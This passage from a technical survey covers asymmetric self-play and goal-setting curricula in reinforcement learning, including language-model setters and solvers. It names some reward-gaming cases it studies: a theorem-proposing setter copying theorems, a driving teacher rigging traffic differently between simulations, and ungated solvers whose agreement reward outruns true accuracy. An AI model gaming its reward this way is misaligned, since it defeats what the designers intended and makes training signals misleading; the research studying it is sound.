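r = −β if t⁺ < t*

If the solver never reaches the goal, t⁺ is 0, so the second line covers failures as well as quick successes. Campero and colleagues tried several values and settled on α = 0.7 and β = 0.3. If s is the probability that the solver reaches the goal in t* steps or more, the setter's average reward is 0.7s − 0.3(1 − s), or s − 0.3. Since s is 0 for both trivial and impossible goals, the setter receives −0.3 for either. Alice, however, receives 1 point for a valid goal that Bob always reaches and 6 for one he never reaches.

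The threshold rises by one step whenever the solver has taken more than t* steps to reach a goal ten times in a row. In early experiments, a fixed threshold also led to harder goals over time, but the right value depended on the size and complexity of the puzzle.

With a moving threshold, the same goal can be useful at one stage of training and trivial at another. In a run that Campero and colleagues examined, the setter first learned to propose nearby tiles as goals, the only ones the solver could reach at that point. As the solver got faster at reaching them, the setter's reward dropped. The setter then proposed goals across rooms and behind doors, and later ones that required the solver to move obstacles. A filter that discarded every nearby tile from the start would have removed the goals the solver first learned from.

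Campero and colleagues tried two smoother rewards, and both did much worse than the original rule. They tried them because the jump at the threshold looks crude, since a goal reached one step too soon is penalized as much as an impossible one. With the original rule, the system learned the two easiest of six puzzles in 7 and 8 million steps. The first smoother version needed 320 and 60 million steps for these and solved none of the other four. The second solved none of the six. They report that the setter often settled on goals that gave it a mediocre reward and did not help with the real task. This is close to a degenerate equilibrium, and they observed it in training rather than deducing it from the incentives.

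The formulas suggest possible reasons, although no experiment isolated them. The version that solved nothing gave a reward of t⁺/t* for goals reached too quickly, so a goal reached in half the threshold time still received half the maximum. Easy goals therefore gave the setter a steady reward. The other version gave 1 − (t⁺ − t*)²/2σ² for a goal the solver reached, where σ sets how fast the reward falls away from the threshold, and −1 for a goal it did not reach. When the solver's time was more than 2σ steps from the threshold, the reward fell below −1, so the setter was penalized more for a very easy goal than for an impossible one.

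The threshold rule also needed two additions. The setter shared the reward for solving the puzzle, and it earned a bonus for naming tiles whose contents change between episodes. Without either addition, the system failed on the four harder puzzles. The shared reward addressed a conflict between the setter's incentives and the designers' aim. A solver that had mastered the puzzle would finish it quickly, so without the shared reward, the setter would earn more by choosing goals that led the solver away from it.

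Campero and colleagues also ran Sukhbaatar and colleagues' own program on the six puzzles. It earned no reward on them, though it did learn in easier puzzles. AMIGo solved the hardest of the six in one run out of five. The comparison favours AMIGo as a whole, but it cannot separate the effect of the threshold from that of the two additions. It also used only the reverse game.

### Whether the filter or the reward does the work

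Plappert and colleagues introduced their filters and their reward together, so their results do not show which mattered more. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) varied the two separately in a language-model version of the game, using Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model with 4 billion parameters. As in *Absolute Zero*, the same model writes short programs and predicts their output.

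A filter, which Pu and colleagues call the data gate, controls which tasks enter the solver's training pool. The gate admits only programs that run successfully and give the same output twice. If it is turned off, any task in a readable format enters the pool.

The solver's reward had two possible versions. One scored answers against the interpreter's output. The other had the solver attempt each task 16 times and gave an answer shared by k attempts a reward of k/16, whether or not it was correct. The setter earned 1 minus the solver's accuracy on its task, so, like Alice, it earned most when the solver always failed. That accuracy was measured against either the interpreter's output or the output the setter claimed.

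Pu and colleagues ran seven combinations on Python programs and on a tiny artificial language with 15 operations on whole numbers. In the artificial language, every accepted expression has exactly one answer, and the model had never seen the notation. The table gives the solver's accuracy on test problems.

| Gate | Answer key for the setter's reward | Solver's reward | Python | Artificial language |
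|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Interpreter | Interpreter | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Interpreter | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Setter's claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Interpreter | Interpreter | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Setter's claim | Interpreter | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Interpreter | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Setter's claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

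On Python, every run with the gate ended far above the starting accuracy, while those without it fell far below, to near zero. The gated runs improved even when the solver's reward did not depend on correctness. Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability under every reward they tried, and that no reward is enough without such a gate.

Without the gate, the runs failed in two ways. When the solver was rewarded for agreement among its 16 attempts, they converged on the same wrong answer. Each attempt then earned the same maximum reward, so learning stalled. Within about 200 steps, the solver's reward exceeded its true accuracy by nearly 1.0, the largest gap possible. When the interpreter supplied the answer key, the pool filled with programs whose output could change between executions, for instance because it depended on the order in which Python listed a set's members.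 No solver could predict such outputs reliably, so even with the interpreter's answers it had little to learn from.

In that second case, however, the gate and the reward are not fully separate. A reward for matching the correct output is meaningful only if the program has one correct output, which the gate guaranteed. The artificial language guarantees this in another way, and there the two ungated runs with an interpreter-checked solver did not collapse. They finished at 0.50 and 0.58, near the starting level of 0.53. The claim that no reward suffices without a gate therefore holds for Python but needs qualifying for the artificial language, where an interpreter-checked reward prevented collapse. Pu and colleagues make much the same point when they describe the interpreter as an implicit gate.

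It is less clear that the gate also improved learning in the artificial language. The test had 150 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 0.04, and the difference between 0.58 without the gate and 0.60 with it could be due to chance.

Pu and colleagues also report a "Grounded Proposer Paradox". With the gate off and agreement as the solver's reward, the Python solver collapsed faster when the setter's reward used the interpreter's answers. They suggest that this setter writes cleaner programs, which makes the solver's attempts more likely to agree. In the artificial language, however, the final score was higher with the interpreter (0.38) than without it (0.18), so the effect may not be general.

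A further experiment gradually loosened the gate on the Python task, using the setter's own claims and the agreement reward. When the gate let through 5 per cent of the tasks that should have failed, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy only fell from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 when the gate let through 20 per cent, but fell to 0.004 at 40 per cent. At that level, a broader average over several kinds of test was 0.329, slightly above its starting value, so it hid the collapse of the one skill the game was training.

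Another run kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then let 5 per cent of failing tasks through. By step 500 its accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 with a strict gate throughout. Pu and colleagues take this as evidence against relaxing the gate even after learning has stabilised. But letting 5 per cent through from the first step had barely reduced test accuracy, and it is hard to see why starting later would do more harm. Some of the difference may be chance variation between runs.

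The gate also confirms only that a task has an answer, not that the task is worth practising. A program that always prints 1 passes because it runs without error and gives the same output twice. The reward discourages the setter from writing such a program, since it is zero for a task that the solver always gets right. The strict gate also failed to maintain the supply of useful tasks. Late in training, fewer than 1 per cent of the setter's proposals entered the pool, which Pu and colleagues attribute to a requirement that tasks match the solver's level. In the run that used the interpreter throughout, the solver learned quickly for 160 steps, then more slowly from old tasks until about step 440, and then stopped improving. Play at that stage was stable and taught the solver almost nothing, which fits the definition of a degenerate equilibrium, although the solver kept the skills it had gained.

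*CompassPlay* (2026) ran the complementary experiment on the *Absolute Zero* game, keeping the filters and replacing only the setter's reward for difficulty. The new reward compares the direction in which training on the proposed task changes the solver's parameters with the direction in which training on 32 reference mathematics problems changes them. The closer the two directions are, the higher the reward. Average accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points on coding tests and 2.7 on mathematics tests. The mathematics gain is less certain because results varied considerably across the three runs. The reference problems also included human-written solutions that the original reward did not use, so some of the improvement may come from them.

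These gains are small compared with the gate's effect in Python, where it made the difference between 0.7 and almost zero, but the reward can still ruin tasks that pass every filter. In a version of *CompassPlay* for proving theorems, the setter saw a theorem that the solver had already proved and earned more when its own theorem trained the solver in a similar direction. The setter learned to copy the theorem it saw, and by round 75 of training, 96 per cent of the theorems that qualified for a reward were near-copies, many with only the names changed. Under a reward for difficulty, the share of copies had fallen below 1 per cent by round 40. Multiplying the direction-based reward by a measure of how much the wording differed from the original suppressed the copying.

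## Impossible goals and what a demonstration guarantees

The data gate works because running a program in an interpreter shows whether its output is fixed. Goals in a physical world can rarely be checked this way, but a demonstration can take the place of the check. Plappert and colleagues point out that if Bob starts from the same state as Alice, in a copy of the same world and with the same body, Alice's path is one solution to the goal she set.

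The argument is simplest if each action has a fixed result. Suppose Alice starts in s₀, takes the actions a₁, a₂, …, a_T and stops in s_T. If Bob takes the same actions from s₀, it also ends in s_T, so some policy reaches the goal.

A demonstration guarantees that the goal is achievable, but Bob may still be unable to learn it from his current policy, because he might have to try millions of action sequences before finding one that works. In Plappert and colleagues' runs without imitation, Bob failed on goals that were just as achievable.

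### When Alice's path is no solution for Bob

In the reverse game, Alice's path from s₀ to s_T proves nothing about the return journey that Bob has to make.

This difference can spoil a goal without making it impossible, as the car in the valley shows. If Alice climbs part of the way up and stops, Bob can return to the start mostly by coasting. Alice earns nothing for the climb if Bob takes less time, and Bob practises rolling downhill, although the target task rewards only climbing out. For this task, Sukhbaatar and colleagues used only the repeat game, where Bob has to climb too because it must match the position and speed at which Alice stopped. With self-play in only 1 per cent of training rounds, Bob learned to escape about as well as agents using two established exploration methods. Policy-gradient training on the target task alone never solved it.

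A task that is easy to do and hard to undo, like stepping off the ledge, causes more damage, because Alice may earn the most by setting only that task. The extreme case is a change nobody can undo, such as dropping a key down a drain. With the maze's settings, suppose Alice makes such a change in one action and then stops. Bob fails after 78 steps, and Alice earns 7.6, the most it can earn for any task that changes something. Neither agent can improve on its policy, and Bob learns nothing. Better exploration by Alice would only lead to this degenerate equilibrium sooner.

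In the repeat game, Bob starts with the key still in place and can learn to drop it in one action. Alice then earns nothing for this task and has to find another. Sukhbaatar and colleagues raise the irreversible case as a possibility but do not report a run in which it happened. They also point out that Alice's best possible reward against a perfect Bob in the reverse game measures how far a world is from being reversible.

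Chance weakens the guarantee even when the world resets. Suppose Alice throws five dice of different colours and stops, and Bob has to match every die in a single throw. Alice's throw makes the goal achievable in Racanière and colleagues' sense, but even a perfect Bob would succeed only once in 7,776 attempts on average. Alice needs no luck to set such a goal, because every result is equally hard to match. In Pu and colleagues' ungated runs, programs with unpredictable outputs defeated the solver in much the same way.

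A looser target can help. In StarCraft, an exact match with Alice's final position was almost impossible, so Sukhbaatar and colleagues compared only totals, and they counted minerals in batches of 25.

Bob also has to choose its actions based on what it can see. Suppose two switches look alike, but one lights a lamp and the other breaks it, and they swap roles at random between rounds. Whenever Alice presses the right switch, the lit lamp becomes Bob's goal. A solution exists each time, but Bob cannot tell which switch Alice pressed, so no policy can succeed in more than half the rounds.

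Even in Plappert and colleagues' system, Alice and Bob may start in exactly the same state only for the first of the five goals. The paper describes no reset between goals, so Bob apparently begins the second goal with the objects where he left them. The success test allows each object to be up to 4 cm and 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) from its target, and it ignores the position of the arm. If Bob repeats the actions Alice used to lift a block, his gripper might therefore miss it. Slightly different actions would probably work, but Alice has not demonstrated them.

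Bob also needs enough time to follow Alice's path. Plappert and colleagues gave Alice 100 steps and Bob 200 in the scenes with blocks, and 250 and 600 in the scenes with assorted objects. Bob could therefore copy Alice's path and still have at least half its time left. But an appendix gives Bob's limit as the number of steps "per object within one episode", which is ambiguous. If the limit resets for each goal, Bob has 400 steps for a goal with two blocks. If it covers all five goals, Bob has 200 steps in a scene with one block to match goals that may have taken Alice 500. The main text mentions a timeout in each of Bob's turns, which suggests that the limit resets.

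The shared allowance in Sukhbaatar and colleagues' revised scheme leaves Bob too little time whenever Alice uses more than half of it.

Alice may also reach a state by accident, as Plappert and colleagues note. In a simulator without randomness, repeating Alice's actions will tip a block onto its edge every time, so the goal is achievable. But a slight change to one action may leave the block flat. Almost none of the paths Bob is likely to try will then work, and Alice's path is a poor one for him to imitate.

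### Goals without a demonstration

A setter that outputs a goal directly does not prove that the goal can be reached. This matters more when a smaller share of the goals it can express is achievable. *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* tested this with a point that moves within a narrow region of a larger space. The point could reach a fifth of the space in two dimensions, but far less than 0.1% in six. A solver that practised on goals drawn uniformly from the whole space did worse as the number of dimensions rose, because more of its practice went into impossible goals.

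The paper's alternative, Goal GAN, chooses goals by their measured difficulty. It is a variant of a generative adversarial network, in which two neural networks train against each other. The generator G turns random noise z into a goal, and the discriminator D scores goals. Training repeats these steps:

1. The solver practises on a batch of goals, and the program records how often it reaches each one.
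2. A goal gets the label y = 1 if the success rate is between 0.1 and 0.9, and y = 0 otherwise.
3. The discriminator learns to give a score of 1 to goals with the label 1, and −1 to all others, including goals fresh from the generator.
4. The generator learns to produce goals that the discriminator scores as 0, halfway between the two.
5. The next batch takes two thirds of its goals from the generator and one third from a store of earlier goals, so that the solver does not forget them.

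The two networks minimise these quantities, where E stands for an average:

V(D) = E[y(D(g) − 1)² + (1 − y)(D(g) + 1)²] + E[(D(G(z)) + 1)²]

V(G) = E[D(G(z))²]

An untrained solver might be able to reach almost none of the goals in an evenly spread first batch. The generator therefore starts by imitating states that the solver happened to visit, which, like Alice's goals, are achievable because an agent has already reached them.

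After that, the labels measure only what the solver can do now. An impossible goal gets a 0, and so does an achievable goal that is still too hard. This does little harm if the solver's range grows steadily, because a goal just outside the range will soon get a 1. The paper assumes that practice on some goals will make nearby goals occasionally reachable, which would produce this growth.

It also assumes that a policy can reliably reach any reachable goal, which is false for the dice and the switches. A goal that even the best policy reaches only half the time would keep its label of 1 forever, and the solver would go on practising it after it had nothing left to learn.

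In the maze with the four-legged robot, about 20 per cent of the goals in each batch had a success rate between 0.1 and 0.9, and this share stayed steady as the solver improved. The other 80 per cent were too easy or too hard, but the method still outperformed self-play there.

### Setter, solver and judge

Racanière and colleagues treat a goal's achievability and its current difficulty as separate problems. Their system has three networks. The solver receives a goal and gets a reward of 1 if it reaches the goal in time and 0 otherwise. The judge J predicts the solver's chance of success. The setter S takes random noise z and a requested success rate f and outputs a goal, g = S(z, f). The setter can also run backwards, from a goal to the noise that would have produced it, so the probability of it proposing any given goal can be calculated.

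In each episode, the program draws f at random between 0 and 1, the setter proposes a goal, and the solver attempts it. The result R, either 1 or 0, trains the judge:

L_judge = −E[R log σ(J(g)) + (1 − R) log(1 − σ(J(g)))]

The judge's raw output can be any number, and the function σ turns it into a probability. The loss is small when the judge gives a high probability to goals the solver then reaches and a low probability to goals it misses.

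The setter minimises the sum of three other losses. The first is for validity, meaning achievability:

L_val = E[−log p(S⁻¹(g + ξ, f))]

Here g is a goal that the solver has achieved, whether or not anyone asked for it, and ξ is a little added noise. If the solver was looking for green and ended up facing something purple, that shows purple is achievable, and this loss makes the setter more likely to propose it. Alice provides the same kind of evidence, but here it comes from the solver. The setter also proposes goals that only resemble past achievements, and there is no proof that those are achievable.

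The second loss is for feasibility:

L_feas = E[(J(S(z, f)) − σ⁻¹(f))²]

The feasibility loss is the squared difference between the judge's output for the proposed goal and the output that would match the requested success rate. If the requested rate is 75 per cent, the matching output is 1.1. A goal that the judge rates at 50 per cent has an output of 0, so the loss is about 1.2. Because the requests cover the whole range, this setter gains nothing by always choosing the hardest goals, whereas Alice usually does. For requests near zero, however, an impossible goal fits about as well as one that is achievable but still too hard, and only the validity loss distinguishes them.

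The third loss is for coverage:

L_cov = E[log p(S(z, f))]

This loss is high when the setter keeps proposing the same few goals and low when it spreads its proposals widely.

A simpler task shows how the losses work together. The solver had to walk to a given point in an L-shaped room. At first the setter proposed points outside the room. The validity loss moved the proposals inside, and they then spread through the room as the solver improved.

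### Removing the losses one at a time

In the furnished room with colour goals, the solver has 500 steps, about 33 seconds, to bring the target colour to the centre of its view. In the harder version, it must show two target colours side by side. Each colour must be within a distance of 0.1 of its target, on a scale where red, green and blue each run from 0 to 1. A single view therefore satisfies at most about 0.4 per cent of possible single-colour goals, and at most about one in 57,000 two-colour goals.

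The second environment, grid-world alchemy, has four two-coloured objects on a small grid. The solver picks up an object by walking over it and can never put it down. If it already holds an object, the two merge, and the new object takes the higher value of each colour component. The goal is to end up with an object of particular colours. Since the order of merging makes no difference, four objects can produce at most 15 results, a tiny fraction of the objects a setter could ask for. Merging also never lowers a colour value, so a mistake can make an achievable goal impossible partway through the episode.

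Racanière and colleagues removed the setter's losses in various combinations, with three training runs for each.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Single colours | Several combinations of losses were enough |
| Colour pairs | Removing any one loss made the solver much worse |
| Alchemy | Validity and coverage were necessary, and feasibility only made results more consistent |

With only the coverage loss on colour pairs, the setter soon spread its proposals almost evenly over the whole space. Most of these tasks were impossible for an expert, or at least for the solver at that stage. Without the coverage loss, the proposals started out less varied and narrowed further.

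The contrast between alchemy and colour pairs probably comes from how hard the achievable goals are for a beginner. Another experiment supports this explanation. Racanière and colleagues trained a solver only on the tasks they ultimately cared about. In the furnished room, these were pairs of 12 bright colours, and the solver learned nothing. At least some of these pairs must have been achievable, because a solver trained on an ordinary setter's goals did eventually learn them. In alchemy, the tasks of interest required merging two objects, and training on those tasks alone worked from early on because the solver could sometimes do them from the start.

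In alchemy, the researchers also had to withhold the reward from a solver that had picked up nothing. Without that rule, they say, the setter could find trivial solutions.

### Achievable in one room, impossible in the next

The validity loss relies on goals the solver reached in earlier episodes. Past success is good evidence only if the world stays similar, because a colour available in one room may be missing from the next. Alice's demonstration avoids this problem, since Bob acts in a copy of the same room.

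Racanière and colleagues repainted the room and everything in it in two random colours each episode, and let the setter and the judge see the room before choosing or rating a goal. Solvers learned better with this setter than with one that could not see the room, and both setters worked much better than random goals. In alchemy, the solver trained with the setter that could see the room came close to matching one trained only on goals known to be possible. With the other setter, the solver usually peaked and then got worse.

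But the setter did not always learn which goals a scene allowed. In a version of alchemy with more objects and colours, it could not reliably propose feasible goals even though it could see every object and colour. In the repainted room, it did better when the researchers used their knowledge of the task to shrink its view to 4 by 4 pixels, which left little except the two colours it needed.

### Goals that were too easy

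Racanière and colleagues also built their own version of Goal GAN and trained the same kind of solver with it. The two methods did about equally well at walking to a point, although Goal GAN was less consistent. On the colour tasks, Goal GAN did worse and tended to propose goals that were too easy.

They suggest that Goal GAN's discriminator was overloaded. When almost every goal is impossible, a network trained to identify goals of middling difficulty may use most of its capacity to learn which goals are possible, and then have trouble finding possible goals that are also hard. In their own system, the validity loss mostly teaches which goals are possible, so the judge mainly has to estimate difficulty. The judge also learns from a single attempt at each goal, whereas Goal GAN needs several attempts to estimate a success rate.

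This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it separately. Their Goal GAN also differed from the original, which kept its store of goals varied by adding a goal only if it was not too close to those already stored. Their version added goals at random, with a probability of 1 per cent. If the measured scores included goals from the store, some of the easy goals may have been old ones that the solver had already mastered.

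### A teacher that must drive its own scenario

*Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play*, from 2024, returned to demonstrations in a world where other agents react. A teacher network controls some of the vehicles in simulated traffic and tries to make the student's vehicles crash. In a second simulation from the same starting positions, the teacher drives every vehicle and has to avoid any crash. The teacher's reward is

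R_T = C_mixed − C_teacher + β × realism

C_mixed is the number of the student's vehicles that collide when teacher and student share the road. C_teacher is the number of vehicles that collide when the teacher drives them all. The realism term, weighted by β, favours traffic that resembles recorded human driving.

Leaving realism aside, suppose one of the teacher's cars hits one of the student's, and the teacher then replays the scene driving both cars. If it avoids the crash, it earns 1. If the cars crash again, both count in C_teacher, and the teacher earns 1 − 2 = −1. A drive without a crash earns 0, so the teacher earns least from an unavoidable crash.

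The formula discourages unsolvable scenarios but does not rule them out. If the student crashes in every scenario and the teacher also crashes in a share q of them, the teacher's average reward is 1 − 2q, which is higher than the reward for uneventful driving when q is below one half. In the repeat game, by contrast, a goal cannot exist until Alice has reached it.

The teacher can also cheat by making the other cars it controls behave differently in the two simulations. They might cut in sharply when the student is driving but leave room when the teacher is. The paper proposes two remedies. The first splits the teacher into an adversary, which makes trouble, and a demonstrator, which has to cope with it and has the same network design as the student. The second records the troublemaking cars' actions in one simulation and replays them in the other, so that teacher and student face the same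 manoeuvres.

The paper proves that a student at equilibrium with its teacher fails a solvable scenario only if every solution is much less realistic than the crash. The proof assumes networks that can represent any policy. In experiments on recorded and hand-designed traffic, the trained student had significantly fewer collisions in both ordinary and dangerous situations. This is evidence of better driving, but it does not show how many of the teacher's scenarios were solvable.

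### Exploring before stating the task

A language-model setter can invent an impossible task, such as one involving a drawer that does not exist. Explorer-Zero, Liu and colleagues' system, requires the setter to explore the environment before it proposes a task. The setter has 30 turns in the household and science simulations and 40 in AppWorld, a set of phone-style applications, and the solver gets at least as many. The setter must carry out its task before it submits the final description, and the program saves the resulting state at that point.

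The demonstration guarantees that the saved state is reachable, but the solver only sees the description, which may leave out part of that state. In one example, the setter declared that it would create a playlist with a given title and add certain songs. It then also made the playlist private, which it had not declared. If the final description also left this out and privacy settings are included when the states are compared, a solver could do everything it was told and still fail.

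A filter rejects some bad descriptions, such as those that repeat a subtask or name an application or object that the setter never used. The share of tasks that passed rose from about 45 per cent early in training to about 80 per cent later. The rise shows that the setter learned to meet the filter's rules, but not that each description matched its saved state.

To keep tasks learnable as well as achievable, the setter's reward depends on p, the share of eight attempts in which the solver succeeds:

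R = 1 − |2p − 1| + 0.3K + 0.3A

K is the number of subtasks the setter declares along the way, and A is the number of different kinds of action it takes. The first part is highest when the solver succeeds half the time, but the other two can outweigh it. A task solved half the time, with one subtask and three kinds of action, earns 2.2, while a task the solver never completes, with three subtasks and six kinds of action, earns 2.7. The reward can therefore favour tasks that are achievable but beyond the present solver.

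Subtasks make such tasks less wasteful. The program saves the state after each subtask, and a solver that fails the whole task still earns a share of the reward for the subtasks it completed. Without this partial credit, a solver with a 1 per cent solve rate on a task would need at least 299 attempts for a 95 per cent chance that their rewards differ. In AppWorld, the share of attempts that earned nothing ended near 22 per cent with subtasks and 39 per cent without.

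Liu and colleagues compared several ways of proposing and checking tasks. Two of these used no saved state from the setter and instead took the most common final state among the solver's attempts as the target. One is their adaptation of R-Zero, an earlier self-play method. The table gives percentage success rates on human-written test tasks.

| Setter | Target state | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
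| None (before training) | | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| States a task at once | Most common among attempts | 4.8 | 29.5 |
| Explores first (R-Zero) | Most common among attempts | 24.8 | 47.3 |
| Explores and does the task | Saved by the setter | 24.7 | 45.8 |
| The same, with subtasks | Saved by the setter | 42.9 | 59.7 |

Liu and colleagues credit the combination of exploring and saving the state for the improvement from the second row to the fourth. But the R-Zero version did just as well without the saved state, which suggests that exploring first produced most of the improvement in these two environments.

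The results were different in ALFWorld, the household simulation. The setter that explored and saved its final state reached 65.7 per cent, the one that stated tasks immediately reached 59.3, and the R-Zero version reached only 24.3. The R-Zero figure comes from a different set of test rooms, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap, since the full method scored about 85 per cent on both sets. Having a demonstrated target may have mattered a great deal in this environment.

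Explorer-Zero still depends on resetting the environment and comparing saved states, which a simulator allows but a live website generally does not. Liu and colleagues describe irreversible and partly hidden environments as an open problem.

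## Setters that keep proposing one kind of goal

A setter can choose goals that are achievable and suitably hard, yet choose nearly the same one every time. The solver then gets good at that goal and may learn little else. Training pushes most setters to narrow their choices this way because doing so maximises their average reward.

Suppose a setter proposes goal i with probability qᵢ and earns an average reward of rᵢ for it. Its overall average is

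q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + … + qₙrₙ

This weighted average can never exceed the largest of the individual rewards, so the setter does best by proposing only the goal with the highest reward. Every round it spends on another goal lowers its average, even if only slightly, unless that goal ties for the highest reward. As Sukhbaatar and colleagues put it, "Alice only wants to find the single hardest thing for Bob", rather than the range of things that Bob finds hard.

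This would do no harm if Alice switched goals over time. Alice would set the hardest goal until Bob learned it. The reward for setting that goal would then fall, and another goal would become the best choice, provided Alice could find it.

### Two rooms, one of which Alice never visits

Suppose a repeat game begins in a hallway between two rooms, with the settings of the light-switch maze (80 shared steps and γ = 0.1). The east room is 10 moves away and the west room 12, so Alice takes 11 steps to set the east room as a goal and 13 to set the west, counting the STOP step. While Bob can't reach either room, Alice earns 5.8 for the east and 5.4 for the west. Choosing each half the time would average 5.6, so training shifts Alice towards the east.

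Bob then practises mostly on the east room and learns the quickest route. Alice now earns nothing there but would still earn 5.4 in the west room. Whether Alice discovers this depends on how often it still goes west.

If going west takes a single decision, Alice will probably recover. When a policy converts scores into probabilities in the standard way, policy-gradient training changes the scores at an average rate proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the probability of choosing west. At q = 0.001, learning is about 250 times slower than at q = 0.5, but it still goes in the right direction.

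But a new goal often takes several unfamiliar actions in a row. Suppose that to enter the west room, Alice must find a switch, press it and walk through the door it opens, and that she does each with probability ε. Suppose too that Bob can already handle every place where Alice might stop partway. Alice's average reward is then 5.4ε³. At ε = 0.01, she reaches the west room in one round out of a million, and doubling ε would add only about 0.00004 to the average. At ε = 0, the slope of the average reward is zero. Always going to the west room would earn Alice 5.4 a round, but small changes gain almost nothing, so the pair is at a local equilibrium and Bob never learns to enter the room.

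Sukhbaatar and colleagues acknowledge that, when updates are small, their proof covers only tasks that Alice already has some chance of setting.

The proof also does not cover neural networks, where practice on one task affects performance on others. Practice in the east might teach Bob to walk towards any target, which would help in the west, but it might equally teach Bob to walk east whatever the target is.

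An entropy bonus on Alice's actions keeps ε above zero, but varied actions do not necessarily produce varied goals, as the random Alice's short walks in the corridor showed.

### Narrow goals in practice

Sukhbaatar and colleagues observed this narrowness in the swimming worm. They plotted where Alice stopped at several stages of one training run. The stopping points shifted as Bob learned, but they tended to lie in one direction, even though self-play included an entropy bonus on actions.

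Self-play still helped the worm with its target task of eating green apples and avoiding red bombs, although neither appeared during self-play. Bob earned reward on this task significantly earlier than agents using two established exploration methods, and ended up performing about as well as one of them. In the version trained with ordinary policy gradient, self-play made up only 10 per cent of training, so Bob could practise other directions on the target task. The worm is therefore evidence of lost coverage but not of a degenerate equilibrium.

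Du, Abbeel and Grover (2022), in *It Takes Four to Tango*, observed a more complete failure when they tested self-play on a point that moves around a square. Both agents started at the centre. Alice earned 1 if Bob failed and 0 otherwise, and Bob also learned by imitating Alice. Within the first 1,000 episodes, Alice's goals converged on a single corner and stayed there. Bob learned to reach that corner but did poorly on new goals. Once Bob can reach the corner and its surroundings, Alice earns zero for any goal there, as in the hallway example after Bob has learned the east room.

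Alice's goals became more varied when Du and colleagues gave it the negative of Bob's reward at every step. Bob's reward was minus its distance from the goal, so Alice's reward was that distance, which still differed between goals that Bob could reach. This probably explains the improvement, although they did not test the explanation separately.

Plappert and colleagues also rewarded Alice for Bob's failures, yet they report a wide range of goals, including several blocks lifted at once and a tower steadied with the robot's arm. One difference is that their objects start each episode in random positions, so even if Alice repeats a behavior, it produces different arrangements.

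A poor mix of goals can make self-play less useful to Bob. In the light-switch maze, Sukhbaatar and colleagues varied the share of self-play rounds that began in the dark from 10 to 90 per cent and measured how much faster Bob learned the target task than without self-play. In both the reverse and the repeat game, self-play helped less as its tasks became less like the target task.

A bad mix can also teach Bob the wrong habit. When most rounds of the reverse game begin in the dark, Bob learns to leave the light off or turn it off, but the target task requires turning it on. The published chart cannot show this harm because it gives unsuccessful runs a speed-up factor of 1, the same as runs in which self-play made no difference.

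### Several Alices, random walks and past opponents

Sukhbaatar and colleagues suggest, but did not test, training several Alices at once with a penalty that stops them from adopting the same policy. The penalty would need to compare the goals the Alices set, because two Alices could take different routes to the same place. Each Alice would also still favour its own most rewarding goal, so three Alices might cover only three kinds of goal at a time.

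Another option is to remove the learned setter. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* does this for tasks with one fixed goal and many starting points. The method finds starting points by taking short random walks from the goal. It begins the next walks from those where the solver succeeds between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, and it draws a third of each training batch from older starting points. Random walks are not biased towards any direction, so the starting points spread outwards from the goal on all sides.

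This method trained robot arms to fit a ring on a peg and turn a key in a lock from many distant positions, which practice from random starting points never achieved. But spreading the starting points evenly wastes practice when the ones that matter all lie far away in one direction.

Plappert and colleagues use past opponents in a fifth of games, so Bob can still get goals that the current Alice no longer sets. If Alice first sets goals in the east and later only in the west, an older copy of Alice can still give Bob practice in the east. Past opponents help less with goals that no earlier Alice set, because no saved copy will propose them.

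To check progress, Plappert and colleagues saved both agents at several points in training, played every Alice against every Bob, and recorded Bob's success rates in a matrix. With two blocks, later Alices set goals that Bob reached less often, and later Bobs did better against the same Alice. This is good evidence against large-scale forgetting, because if the agents had been cycling through the same goals, a late Bob would have done badly against some early Alice whose goals an earlier Bob had mastered.

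The matrix is weaker evidence about the variety of goals. Each entry is an average over all the goals that one Alice set, so Bob could lose a rare skill without changing the number much. Bob could also succeed less often on a later Alice's goals even if she set only one kind of very hard goal. The results also don't show that past opponents prevented forgetting, because none of the published ablations, which remove one component at a time, removed past opponents.

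### Regret as the setter's reward

A setter can also compare two solvers using regret, the difference between their returns on the same goal. A return is the total reward from one attempt, usually with later rewards counting for less. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* used regret to reward a program that designs environments, and Du and colleagues adapted it to goals.

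Suppose each solver earns 1 for reaching a goal and 0 for missing it. If solver A succeeds with probability a and solver B with probability b, a setter that favours A earns a − b on average. It earns nothing for a trivial goal, which both solvers reach, or an impossible one, which both miss. It earns most for a goal that A always reaches and B never does. A's success also shows that the goal is achievable, as Alice's demonstration does.

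A setter rewarded for regret can still propose a narrow range of goals, because it maximises an average and so does best by repeating the goal with the highest regret. It also gets no signal from goals that defeat both solvers. These may be nearly all goals early in training, when both solvers are about equally unskilled.

### Curriculum Self Play

Du and colleagues address these weaknesses with Curriculum Self Play (CuSP), which has two solvers and two goal generators. They call the solvers Alice and Bob, but neither sets goals, so the names A and B are clearer here. Generator G_A earns A's return minus B's, and generator G_B earns B's return minus A's. Each round runs as follows:

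1. Each generator proposes a goal.
2. Solver A attempts G_A's goal, solver B attempts G_B's, and both learn from the result.
3. The solvers swap goals, try again and learn from that result too.
4. Both generators learn from the regrets on both goals.

Each solver thus gets one goal from a generator that is rewarded when the solver succeeds and another from a generator that is rewarded when it fails. With only G_A, the system could neglect goals that A had forgotten, because A's failures reduce G_A's reward. A's failure on a goal increases G_B's reward if B can still reach it, so G_B has an incentive to propose that goal again.

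To spread the goals out, each generator G also earns an entropy bonus. It maximises

E[regret(g)] + αH(G)

where H(G) is larger when the proposals are more varied, and α sets the weight of the bonus. If the generator could take any form, its best choice would be to propose each goal with a probability proportional to exp(regret/α).

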